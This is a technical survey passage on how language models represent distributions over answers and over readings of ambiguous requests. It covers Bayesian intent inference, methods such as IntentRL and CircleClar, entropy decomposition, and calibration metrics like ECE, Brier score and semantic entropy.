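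Model size alone doesn't determine how well a model describes a distribution or draws from it. Jang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama could write lists of draws that stayed within 0.10 of all five simple targets, so a model much smaller than GPT-4o can describe simple distributions. But the larger untrained models that Arabi and colleagues tried were no better at drawing than the small one. Nobody has yet varied model size and target difficulty in the same experiment, so it is worth checking a written distribution on cases with known answers before relying on it, especially with a small model.

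Training can also bring a model's outputs closer to a target distribution. Arabi and colleagues had the model answer each prompt 64 times and rewarded each answer by twice the difference between its target probability and its share of the other 63. With a 70/30 target and 61 As among the 64 answers, each A gets a reward of about −0.5 and each B about +0.5. An hour of this training on one GPU cut the median excess TV on the unfamiliar distributions from 0.589 to 0.376, with almost no change on two general benchmarks. Ordinary supervised training on the target probabilities reached 0.406 but lowered scores by 10 points on one benchmark and 23 on the other. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes base models on more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including opinions, preferences and random draws. On tasks held out from training, the fine-tuned models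 usually matched the base models and sometimes beat them, while the developers' own tuned versions were often worse than both. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning on human behavior improved two models' population-level scores by 46% to 63% but their predictions of individuals by only 4% to 12%.

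## Asking for several interpretations of a request

Unlike a 70/30 target, an ambiguous request doesn't state the options or how often each should come up. A request to name a US state has one meaning and fifty acceptable answers, but "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" could be about either of two films. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is a Clarification?* that the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A user who means the 1967 film has no use for the second answer, so varying the answer at random would only make the model wrong some of the time. A *belief over intent* would be more useful. This is a set of possible meanings, each weighted by how likely it is to be what the user meant.

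### Bayes' rule for a request

Call the request $r$, a possible meaning $m$, and the context $c$, which includes who is asking and what they have said so far. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each meaning:

$$P(m\mid r,c) \propto P(m\mid c)\;P(r\mid m,c)$$

The first factor is the prior, the chance, before we see the request, that this user wants $m$. The second is the likelihood, the chance that a user who wants $m$ would write these words. Multiplying the two for every meaning and dividing each product by the sum of the products gives weights that add up to 1.

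Suppose a user tells an assistant with server access to "delete the old log files". The table shows how to calculate the weights for three interpretations, using invented numbers.

| Reading | Prior | Chance of this wording | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs more than 30 days old | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Compressed archives of past logs | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Logs from a program no longer in use | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

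The first two readings start out equally likely, but the first ends up with twice the weight of the second because people who want to delete compressed archives often say so explicitly. The real chance of anyone writing this exact sentence is tiny, but only the ratios between readings matter.

This use of the rule is older than chat assistants. *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* (2013) describes applying it to help queries in Microsoft Office, using a hand-built model of how each goal affects the words people type. A language model can now supply the likelihood instead. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), the model simulates a person with a given goal, and the system uses the probability it assigns to the user's actual words. "I want a cake" should be more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

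Both calculations need a list of goals to compare. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) considers every possible goal, and acknowledges that this stops working when there are too many. Nobody can list everything a free-text request might mean. The probabilities are also hard to trust, because a model's log-probabilities shift with typos and text length, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) note in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*.

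When prompted for a list of weighted interpretations, a model generates the meanings and rough estimates of their final weights without doing the calculation, so the list approximates the left side of the rule. This doesn't test whether the user's real meaning is on the list, whether the implied prior suits this user, or whether the wording has shifted the weights by the right amount. Weights that add up to 1 aren't evidence of any of these, since a program can rescale any set of numbers to do so.

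One partial test is to add a new fact to the context. If the two readings' weights start at a ratio of 2:1, and the fact doubles the prior odds of the first reading over the second without affecting how people would word either request, the ratio should become 4:1.

*SayWhen* (2026) describes a system that prepares a reply before the user has finished speaking. One call returns several weighted guesses at the rest of the sentence, but the paper says that the weights are not calibrated probabilities. The system's main version ignores the weights and plans for all four guesses. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) also keeps a weighted set of hypotheses in plain language. It draws them from the model's prior without computing their prior probabilities, then gets the likelihood by testing each one against labelled examples. A single ambiguous request comes with no such examples.

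### A prompt for up to five readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, have the model pair each interpretation with an answer. Their prompt, IntentPrompt, gives the model a question and context, such as a passage or the layout of a database. The model first checks the question for ambiguities. If the question is clear, it writes one interpretation and one answer. Otherwise it writes up to five interpretations, each followed by its answer. Each interpretation has to be a "self-contained, precise reformulation of the question", and different interpretations should lead to meaningfully different answers.

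One of their examples is a request to a film database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. In SQL, the language for querying databases, the two versions differ by a pair of parentheses, so a user who saw only the query could easily miss the difference.

The prompt doesn't ask for probabilities, so the model returns a set of possible meanings without estimating how likely each one is. A system that needs those estimates has to get them separately.

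#### Training a model to list readings

Saparina and Lapata also trained a model for this task with reinforcement learning, which they call IntentRL. The training data need only contain the acceptable answers to each question, without any written interpretations. A program pairs the model's answers with the reference answers, each used at most once, so that the total similarity $S$ is as high as possible. With $n$ reference answers and $k$ answers from the model, the reward is

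$$R = \begin{cases} S/n & \text{if the question is ambiguous} \\ S/k & \text{if it is clear} \end{cases}$$

If an ambiguous question has two reference answers, a response scores 0.5 for finding one and 1 for finding both, however many wrong answers it also includes. On a clear question, a response scores 1 if it gives only the right answer and 0.25 if it adds three others. The scoring therefore penalizes invented interpretations only when the question is clear.

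The experiments used three datasets. Abg-CoQA contains conversations about a passage, and its test set has 123 ambiguous and 932 clear questions. Ambrosia contains database requests, with 131 ambiguous and 309 clear ones in its test set. AmbiQT has 1,954 requests about more complex, real-world databases and was used only for testing. The trained model was Qwen3 4B, and the baselines included ordinary SFT of the same model and several other models given only the prompt. The table covers only ambiguous questions. Recall is the percentage of reference answers found, and "complete" is the percentage of questions for which the model found all of them.

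| Method | Abg-CoQA recall | Abg-CoQA complete | Ambrosia recall | Ambrosia complete | AmbiQT complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Qwen3 4B | 62.3 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Prompt, Qwen3 235B | 63.1 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| Prompt, GPT-5.4 (high effort) | not tested | not tested | 50.3 | 16.0 | not tested |
| SFT, Qwen3 4B | 48.1 | 20.3 | 68.5 | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| IntentRL, Qwen3 4B | 78.1 | 61.0 | 82.4 | 74.1 | 49.1 |

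GPT-5.4 found all the answers to 8.4% of Ambrosia's ambiguous requests at low reasoning effort and only 16.0% at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro found them all for 14.5%. DisambigParse, an earlier system that writes the interpretations first and then the queries, reached 30.5%.

The Ambrosia results overstate a small trained model's lead over a large prompted one. IntentRL was trained on Ambrosia's own training questions, so it could learn which kinds of ambiguity to expect and which columns a correct query should return. On AmbiQT, a fairer test, IntentRL's lead over the prompted 235-billion-parameter model shrinks from 56 points to 11, which is still a strong result for a model of its size. SFT did no better on AmbiQT than the prompt alone.

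Saparina and Lapata repeated ambiguous training questions until they outnumbered clear ones three to one. Without this step, only 15.5% of replies to ambiguous questions were complete on Abg-CoQA and 9.2% on Ambrosia, because a single answer earned a good reward on most of the training data.

Three annotators also judged whether the interpretations fitted their answers for 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset, and about 90% of the judgments were positive. This shows that the interpretations explain the answers, but not that a user could plausibly have meant them. Writing the interpretations out made little difference to accuracy, since a version trained to give only the answers was complete on 61.8% of Abg-CoQA questions and 71.8% of Ambrosia questions. The main benefit is that a person can see what each answer assumes.

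#### Sampling the same question instead

If a model's output distribution already included the different readings of a request, sampling several answers to the plain question would reveal them. Saparina and Lapata tested this on Qwen3 4B without additional training. On Abg-CoQA, one sample covered every answer for 10.6% of ambiguous questions, ten samples did so for 18.7%, and a single reply listing up to five answers did so for 35.8%. On Ambrosia, ten samples never covered every answer, and the single reply did so for only 2.3% of questions.

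They conclude that a model's output distribution doesn't inherently capture ambiguity. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from one small model, especially since they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, which both narrow the output. But their results do show that ten identical answers are poor evidence that a request has only one meaning.

### Sampling a plan before the response

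*Intent-factored generation* sounds like the same idea, but its "intent" is a plan for the coming response rather than the user's meaning. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, split sampling into two stages:

1. The model samples a short intent $i$, such as a few keywords or a one-line summary, at a high temperature.
2. It samples the response $r$ at a lower temperature, with both the prompt and the intent in its context.

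Changing one keyword can change the subject of the whole response, and the lower temperature in the second stage keeps the text coherent. For long solutions, the model alternates between the two stages, writing an intent before each step. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this with a few examples or fine-tune one on text with added intents.

The entropy of the response is

$$H(r) = H(i) + H(r\mid i) - H(i\mid r)$$

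The first term is the variety of plans, the second is the variety of responses to a given plan, and the last is the uncertainty about the plan once the response is known. If the second stage's temperature is so high that the response no longer depends on the plan, the last term cancels the first. Ahmed and colleagues therefore raise the temperature mainly in the first stage.

In a test on 182 programming problems, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B wrote its intents as comments in the code. With ten attempts per problem, the method solved 55 problems, compared with 48 for ordinary sampling, but with one attempt it solved 30, compared with 34. The lower score on single attempts is worth accepting when a program can test every attempt. On mathematics problems, the prompt also raised first-attempt accuracy from 60.0% to 70.5% when the intent was a dense summary of the next step, but one-word intents lowered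 it to 35.3%. Using the same temperature for both stages worked just as well on the mathematics problems, so writing a plan accounts for some of the benefit. In a separate test on chat responses, a model trained with intents scored better on quality at any given level of diversity, but its responses also rated higher on several measures of toxicity.

For the log files, a set of intents might contain three ways of writing a command that deletes files over 30 days old. One could change the prompt so that the first stage samples readings of the request instead, but a high temperature would then distort their probabilities. If each reading were a single token, a temperature of 2 would turn probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. That helps someone who wants to explore unlikely readings, but it nearly doubles the chance of acting on the least likely one.

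### Splitting the entropy of the answers

Once a system has a set of readings with weights, it can work out how much of its uncertainty comes from not knowing what the user meant. Let $M$ be the meaning, $w_m$ the weight of reading $m$, and $Y$ the answer or action. Then

$$H(Y) = I(Y;M) + \sum_m w_m\,H(Y\mid m)$$

The mutual information $I(Y;M)$ is the part of the entropy due to differing interpretations. Learning the meaning would reduce the entropy by this amount on average. The sum is the entropy that remains once the interpretation is fixed.

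In the log-file example, suppose each reading fixes exactly which files to delete and no two readings pick out the same files. The remaining part is then zero. Using logarithms to base 2, which give entropy in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats), the total is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

and all of it comes from interpretation. Now suppose that under the first reading the model can't tell whether the company's cutoff is 30 or 90 days, and each seems equally likely. That adds 1 bit of uncertainty 60% of the time. The total rises to 1.90 bits. Learning the user's meaning would still leave 0.60 bits on average: a full bit if the user means the first reading, and nothing otherwise.

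The split is between actions, so readings that lead to the same action count as one. If the compressed archives on this server are exactly the logs more than 30 days old, the first two readings lead to the same deletion. That leaves two actions, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

#### Input clarification ensembling

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this split for language models when GPT-3.5 was current. One model writes several clarifications of a question, and a second model answers each clarified version ten times. The method groups answers with the same meaning, averages the answer distributions across clarifications, and takes the entropy of that average as the total. The weights in the average reflect what the clarifying model tends to write, not a separate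 estimate of what users mean.

Hou and colleagues checked whether the interpretation part was larger for ambiguous questions. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one (guessing gives 0.5). On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real search questions, the interpretation part scored 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.55 for the entropy of answers to the original question. With clarifications from human annotators, the method reached 0.90, so most of the difficulty was in finding the interpretations rather than in the calculation that followed.

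They call the interpretation part *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning that better training can't remove it, and the remaining part *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning that the model lacks knowledge. They acknowledge that the second label is correct only if ambiguity is the only source of randomness. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the counterexample of a fair coin. Asking whether it will land heads is unambiguous, yet even an ideal model would have 1 bit of entropy left. That bit would be labelled epistemic, which would wrongly imply that the model could be improved.

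Vashurin and colleagues therefore divide the total entropy into three parts, using several models and several clarifications of each question. The first part, interpretation, measures how much each model's answers change between clarifications. The second measures disagreement between the models, which serves as a sign of missing knowledge. The third is the randomness that remains within each model once the meaning is fixed, though it can also reflect gaps in knowledge that all the models share.

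They repeated the ambiguity test on 1,971 AmbigQA questions with newer models, using GPT-5.6 Luna to write five clarifications per question. The interpretation part scored 0.60 to 0.67, while the entropy of ordinary answers stayed at about 0.5. The answering models and question samples differed from those of Hou and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but using a newer clarifying model hasn't made subtle ambiguity easy to detect. When the researchers instead deleted the key information from a passage, the interpretation part scored 0.77 to 0.79. The entropy of ordinary answers reached 0.73 to 0.78 in that test, so the clarifications added little.

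Answer frequencies alone can't show how much of a model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question and how much from ignorance. If half of a model's answers are Holloway and half are Johansson, the question may have two readings with one answer each, or one reading whose answer the model doesn't know. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) infers the source from a set of answers without rewriting the question, which can work only if the answers contain other clues, such as a mention of which film they refer to. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that standard uncertainty measures don't separate ambiguity from ignorance, even in combination, so it adds an ambiguity classifier. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) traces the ambiguity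 to particular parts of the request, which in the log-file request would ideally be the word "old".

### Errors in the list and its weights

A missing reading makes all the others look more likely than they are. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user wanted to delete logs from a server the company has replaced, but the model doesn't list this reading. The correct weights of the three listed readings would be 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the list doesn't show that a reading is missing. If the fourth reading also determines a single action, the true entropy is 1.76 bits instead of 1.30. A limit of five readings can cause the same problem. About 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five, and one has 41.

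Tang and colleagues add that a model can only answer the readings it has the facts for. A model that has never encountered the 1967 film can't offer Sterling Holloway, however well it handles ambiguity. Their method, CircleClar, looks for the valid answers that a particular model can reach:

1. It asks the model several times for all plausible answers and pools them.
2. For each answer, the model writes a version of the question that should have only that answer.
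3. The model answers each new question several times.
4. The method keeps an answer if it is the most frequent one and comes up often enough.

The check removes many invented readings, but it can't add missing ones. On 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, Tang and colleagues used an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to compare the answers each method found with those the model could reach. With the mid-sized Qwen3-30B, CircleClar scored 46 and a single request for all plausible answers scored 24.5. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 49 and 47, and on Ambrosia's database requests the single request did slightly better. Larger models invent fewer answers, so they benefit less from the check. A factual error that the model repeats every time will pass the check, and the method doesn't assign weights to the readings it keeps.

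A model trained to find more readings can still list alternatives when a question has only one. On clear Abg-CoQA questions, only 41% of IntentRL's answers matched the reference, about the same as for the untrained model with the same prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 71% but missed far more of the real ambiguities. Saparina and Lapata consider extra readings safer than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable when a person will read the list, but less so when a program picks one reading at random.

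Near-duplicates are another problem. For the film request, IntentRL wrote five interpretations, but four expressed the same logic in slightly different SQL, so a program that picked one at random would choose that meaning 80% of the time. Comparing the query results exposes such duplicates, and CircleClar likewise merges readings that lead to the same answer. Readings of vague requests are harder to sort. In *Let Me Clarify* (2026), two people grouped readings of vague descriptions of essays by whether the readings would pick out the same essays, and even they found it hard to decide when an extra detail made a reading different.

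The weights may depend on how the prompt presents the readings. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the probabilities written by older models broke the basic rules of probability and varied when the researchers repeated the question. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a similar problem in people, who rate an event as more likely when the alternative is that it doesn't happen than when the alternative is a list of separate possibilities. If models do the same, splitting "some other logs" into several readings would lower the weight of the first reading, even though the user's request hasn't changed.

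A user's reply should change the weights too. If the user says that age doesn't matter, the first reading drops out and the other two should rise to 0.75 and 0.25. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that adopt one reading early and keep using it even after a clarification contradicts it.

Testing for order effects takes little compute, since three readings can be listed in only six orders. Suppose the weight of the first log-file reading ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the order, while the other two kept their 3:1 ratio. The entropy would be 1.46 bits at 0.4 and 0.88 bits at 0.8. At 0.4, the compressed archives would have a weight of 0.45 and become the most likely target for deletion.

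## Whether the recovered spread measures uncertainty

A language model can write different jokes about coffee without being unsure of anything. Suppose it gives four jokes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives the same probabilities to four possible birth years for a minor painter and to four readings of an ambiguous request. All three lists have an entropy of 1.28 nats. But all four jokes might be good, so the spread among them doesn't indicate a possible mistake. At most one birth year is right, and it could be looked up. Only the user can confirm which reading of the request is right.

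More varied jokes are therefore no evidence that a method measures uncertainty. When the doubt is about a fact or about the user's meaning, a useful set of probabilities should pass four tests:

1. The probabilities match how often the answers are right.
2. They agree with other measures of the same model's confidence, such as its token probabilities or the frequencies of its sampled answers.
3. They stay much the same when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning.
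4. They rise and fall by suitable amounts when the model gets new evidence.

Only the first test checks the model against the facts, but the others can reveal a bad measure of uncertainty even when nobody knows the right answer.

### Scoring probabilities against answers

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by their stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin it compares the average probability with the share of answers that were right. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers,

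$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b|$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that were right and $\text{conf}_b$ the average probability. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each probability $c_j$ and its outcome $z_j$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac1N\sum_j (c_j - z_j)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC, used earlier to measure how well ambiguous questions were detected, is here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1.

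Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. If it states 60% confidence every time, its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it states 99% for the six right answers and 95% for the four wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.37. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. It is 0.24 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give constant forecasts, as in the first case, as a reason to report AUROC alongside ECE.

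Most studies apply these scores only to the top answer. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition of calibration in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. Among cases where a model gives the same full set of probabilities, each option must be right as often as its probability implies. If the log-file readings have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a low ECE on the top answer supports the 0.6 but doesn't test whether the 0.3 should have been 0.1.

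### Written probabilities and right answers

Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that early studies disagreed about whether stated confidence or sampling was more reliable. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the probabilities models stated were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that agreement among sampled answers was a better guide than stated confidence, which mostly fell between 80% and 100%. Jhang (2026) reports in *Hearsay or Fact?* that, in Tian and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4 for four guesses with probabilities instead of one lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on two benchmarks and raised it on a third.

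Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models for a full distribution instead. They compared three prompts on three multiple-choice and two open-ended benchmarks, most of them medical. The first prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, and the second for two guesses with a probability each. The third asked for all possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1, and on open-ended questions it included the option "None of the above" to cover everything the model hadn't listed. They took the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. The table gives the results on the open-ended questions.

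| Model | ECE, one answer | ECE, two guesses | ECE, full distribution | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The full distribution greatly improved calibration but only slightly improved ranking. These models were overconfident, so anything that lowered their confidence would have reduced ECE. A distribution lowers it because the top answer must share probability with the others. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) gives the same reason for using this kind of prompt.

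Calibration got worse when Wang, Ma and Liu dropped the prompt's requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. ECE on the multiple-choice questions rose from 0.20 to 0.39 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.14 to 0.22 for GPT-4.1. When a program then divided the probabilities by their total, ECE fell to 0.15 and 0.11, lower than when the models had to make them add up. Simple arithmetic can therefore provide much of the improvement in calibration. However, the ranking was worse on open-ended questions, where AUROC was 0.64 and 0.67 with the program's division, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 when the models had to make the numbers add up. This suggests that thinking about the alternatives brings out some knowledge of which answers are doubtful.

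The advantage in ranking may disappear after training. Wang, Ma and Liu also trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that penalized inaccurate confidence. On open-ended questions, the full distribution still had the lowest ECE, at 0.09 compared with 0.25 for a single answer, but AUROC was about 0.75 with all three prompts. Even before this training, the full distribution gave Qwen3-4B a worse ECE and Brier score than a single stated confidence on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems.

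"None of the above" matters because a list of candidates can miss the right answer. Without that option, Qwen3-4B's ECE on open-ended questions rose from 0.33 to 0.50. The standard verbalized sampling prompt doesn't include it, and results from Zhang and colleagues suggest how much probability it might need. On their 300 SimpleQA questions, all five verbalized candidates were wrong 55.2% of the time. In those cases, rescaling the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1 would have assigned all the probability to wrong answers. Asking each question five separate times produced at least one right answer for 43.0% of the questions, compared with 44.8% for verbalized sampling, so the more varied candidates barely raised the chance of including a right answer.

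#### When the confidence itself collapses

A stated confidence is generated text, and it can collapse like any other. Wang, Luo and colleagues had three small reasoning models answer mathematics problems ten times each and state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate confidence reduced ECE for one of these models, Qwen3-8B, but didn't improve AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang, Luo and colleagues explain that this kind of training can only reinforce numbers that the model writes. If it almost never writes 0.3, it gets almost no chance to learn when 0.3 would be right. They improved both calibration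 and ranking by first fine-tuning the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values.

### Comparing measures of the same model

If written probabilities, token probabilities and sampled frequencies all measured one underlying belief, they should at least rank answers in a similar order. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) compared written probabilities with token probabilities using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) used the same statistic for machine translation and found little to no correlation in two models, even though the two kinds of measure performed about equally well. If both had tracked correctness closely, they would have correlated with each other, so both were probably weak measures of correctness.

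When two measures of a model's uncertainty disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. GPT-4o can write down a 70/30 split that its sampled answers never follow, and in that case the samples are wrong. Even when two measures agree, both can be wrong in the same way.

An appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper examines the calibration of verbalized probabilities by correlating them with how often each answer, such as a US state, country or programming language, appears in a text corpus. It does not test accuracy. The correlation is a reasonable check on whether a model has recovered something like the base model's distribution, but if it were used to judge beliefs, it would reward a model for giving a common misconception a high probability.

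Shi and colleagues compared written and sampled probabilities in a task where another agent has to rely on them. Two agents each saw half the cells of a 6-by-6 maze and took turns for four rounds sending messages about the next move. A message was one proposed move, a written probability for each move, or the frequencies of the moves in ten sampled responses. They tested four models on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each.

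Written probabilities worked about as well as a single proposed move, or worse, for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. Shi and colleagues trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct these probabilities, using only the current and previous messages. After four rounds, the average success rate for all four models was at least twice as high with the correction as without it. This is good evidence that raw written probabilities can contain useful information but be too biased to use.

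The correction may be simpler than it sounds, because the correct move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, the network worked about as well as a crude rule that replaced the model's probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever the model favored up or left. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule, so it had learned something beyond it.

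GPT-4.1-mini did better with sampled probabilities than with written ones, but GPT-5.4-nano did about equally well with both. GPT-5.4-nano's sampled frequencies were highly overconfident except when all ten responses agreed. Shi and colleagues suspect that this overconfidence is a result of more alignment training.

### When every sample agrees

*Semantic entropy* is a widely used way to turn repeated samples into a measure of uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed it for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. A program samples several responses, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

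$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k p(C_k)\log p(C_k)$$

where $p(C_k)$ is the share of probability in group $C_k$. Suppose ten samples say "Paris" six times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" once. If each sample counts equally, the entropy of the exact wordings is 0.90 nats, but the entropy of the meanings is only 0.33, since nine of the ten give the same answer.

If all the samples have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy with Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B on English and Chinese factual questions. Over all questions, it was useful for detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77. On the questions where every sample agreed, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, because every answer had the same score. In some datasets, nearly half of these answers were wrong.

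Preference tuning can make unanimous mistakes more common. If the three jokes in the typicality example were answers to a factual question, and the most common one were a misconception, tuning with $\gamma = 4$ would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.87. The chance that five samples all repeat it would rise from 3% to 50%, although tuning would add no information about the question. Liu's comparison of base and tuned Qwen3-14B shows how large the change in agreement can be.

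Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can have a similar effect, even though it rewards only right answers. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after this training. The entropy of the answers fell at every level of difficulty, but accuracy improved mainly on problems that the model could already solve fairly often. Of the problems it solved 65 to 128 times before training, 83% were solved more than 128 times afterwards. Of those it solved only 1 to 4 times before training, 61% stayed in that range, 17% fell to zero and 22% improved.

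Their explanation is that the training method compares several answers, such as eight, to the same problem. If all eight are wrong, there is no correct answer to reinforce, so the easier problems determine how the model changes. Greater agreement after training can therefore come with better answers on moderately hard problems and more consistent errors on the hardest ones.

Some information about these errors remains in the model even when its samples agree. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 12, 11 and 10. Ma and colleagues expect the level to be higher on material the model has learned well. They replaced the probabilities in the calculation with raw logits, which raised AUROC on unanimous answers from 0.5 to between 0.59 and 0.67. The gain is modest, and the method requires access to raw logits, which most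 closed models don't provide.

### The same answer after a different prompt

Kim and Kang tested how strongly confidence measures depend on the surrounding text. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, for 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. The researchers then kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and calculated the guess's token probability after different prompts. To avoid penalizing long answers, they used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

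The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. The average ECE was 0.31 in both cases, but the token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high, on average, after the original prompt. Their AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, compared with 0.70 for the stated probabilities. Whether stated or token probabilities looked better therefore depended on the prompt. Under each metric, the better of the two clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

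Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, not from the request for a probability, which makes the result less alarming. After a bare question, a model may be likely to begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer can have a low probability even when the model's confidence in it is high. The token probability then reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the fact. A poor correlation between written and token probabilities could therefore easily be due to a problem with the token probabilities. The effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters but was weaker in base models.

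Stated probabilities also depended on how the answer was worded. In another experiment, Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability that the answer was right. For trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the model gave the dataset's standard form a probability 0.114 higher than the first alternative form, although both were correct.

The models also barely separated right answers from plausible wrong ones. On average, they assigned a correct answer a probability only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They assigned both answers the same probability in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer a higher one in 22%. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it assigned its own wrong answer about the same probability as the correct one.

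This is a serious problem for weighted lists, since the weights are supposed to distinguish between candidate answers to a single question. But these were fairly small models that were given one candidate at a time, and a model given the candidates side by side might do better.

### Movement with new evidence

People who see wet ground and open umbrellas infer that it has rained, but they should become less sure after learning of a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang tested whether models' probabilities change in this way. The test used 240 image captions, each paired with a statement that might be true of the scene and two further sentences, one making the statement more likely and the other making it less likely. In separate calls, a model gave the statement's probability without and with one of these two sentences.

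Jhang compared prompting for a single probability with prompting for five estimates of that probability, each with a weight, a method inspired by verbalized sampling. A program then took the weighted average of the five estimates. The table gives the results for the three main models. An answer is extreme if it is at most 5% or at least 95%, and movement is the average change in the correct direction, in percentage points.

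| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |

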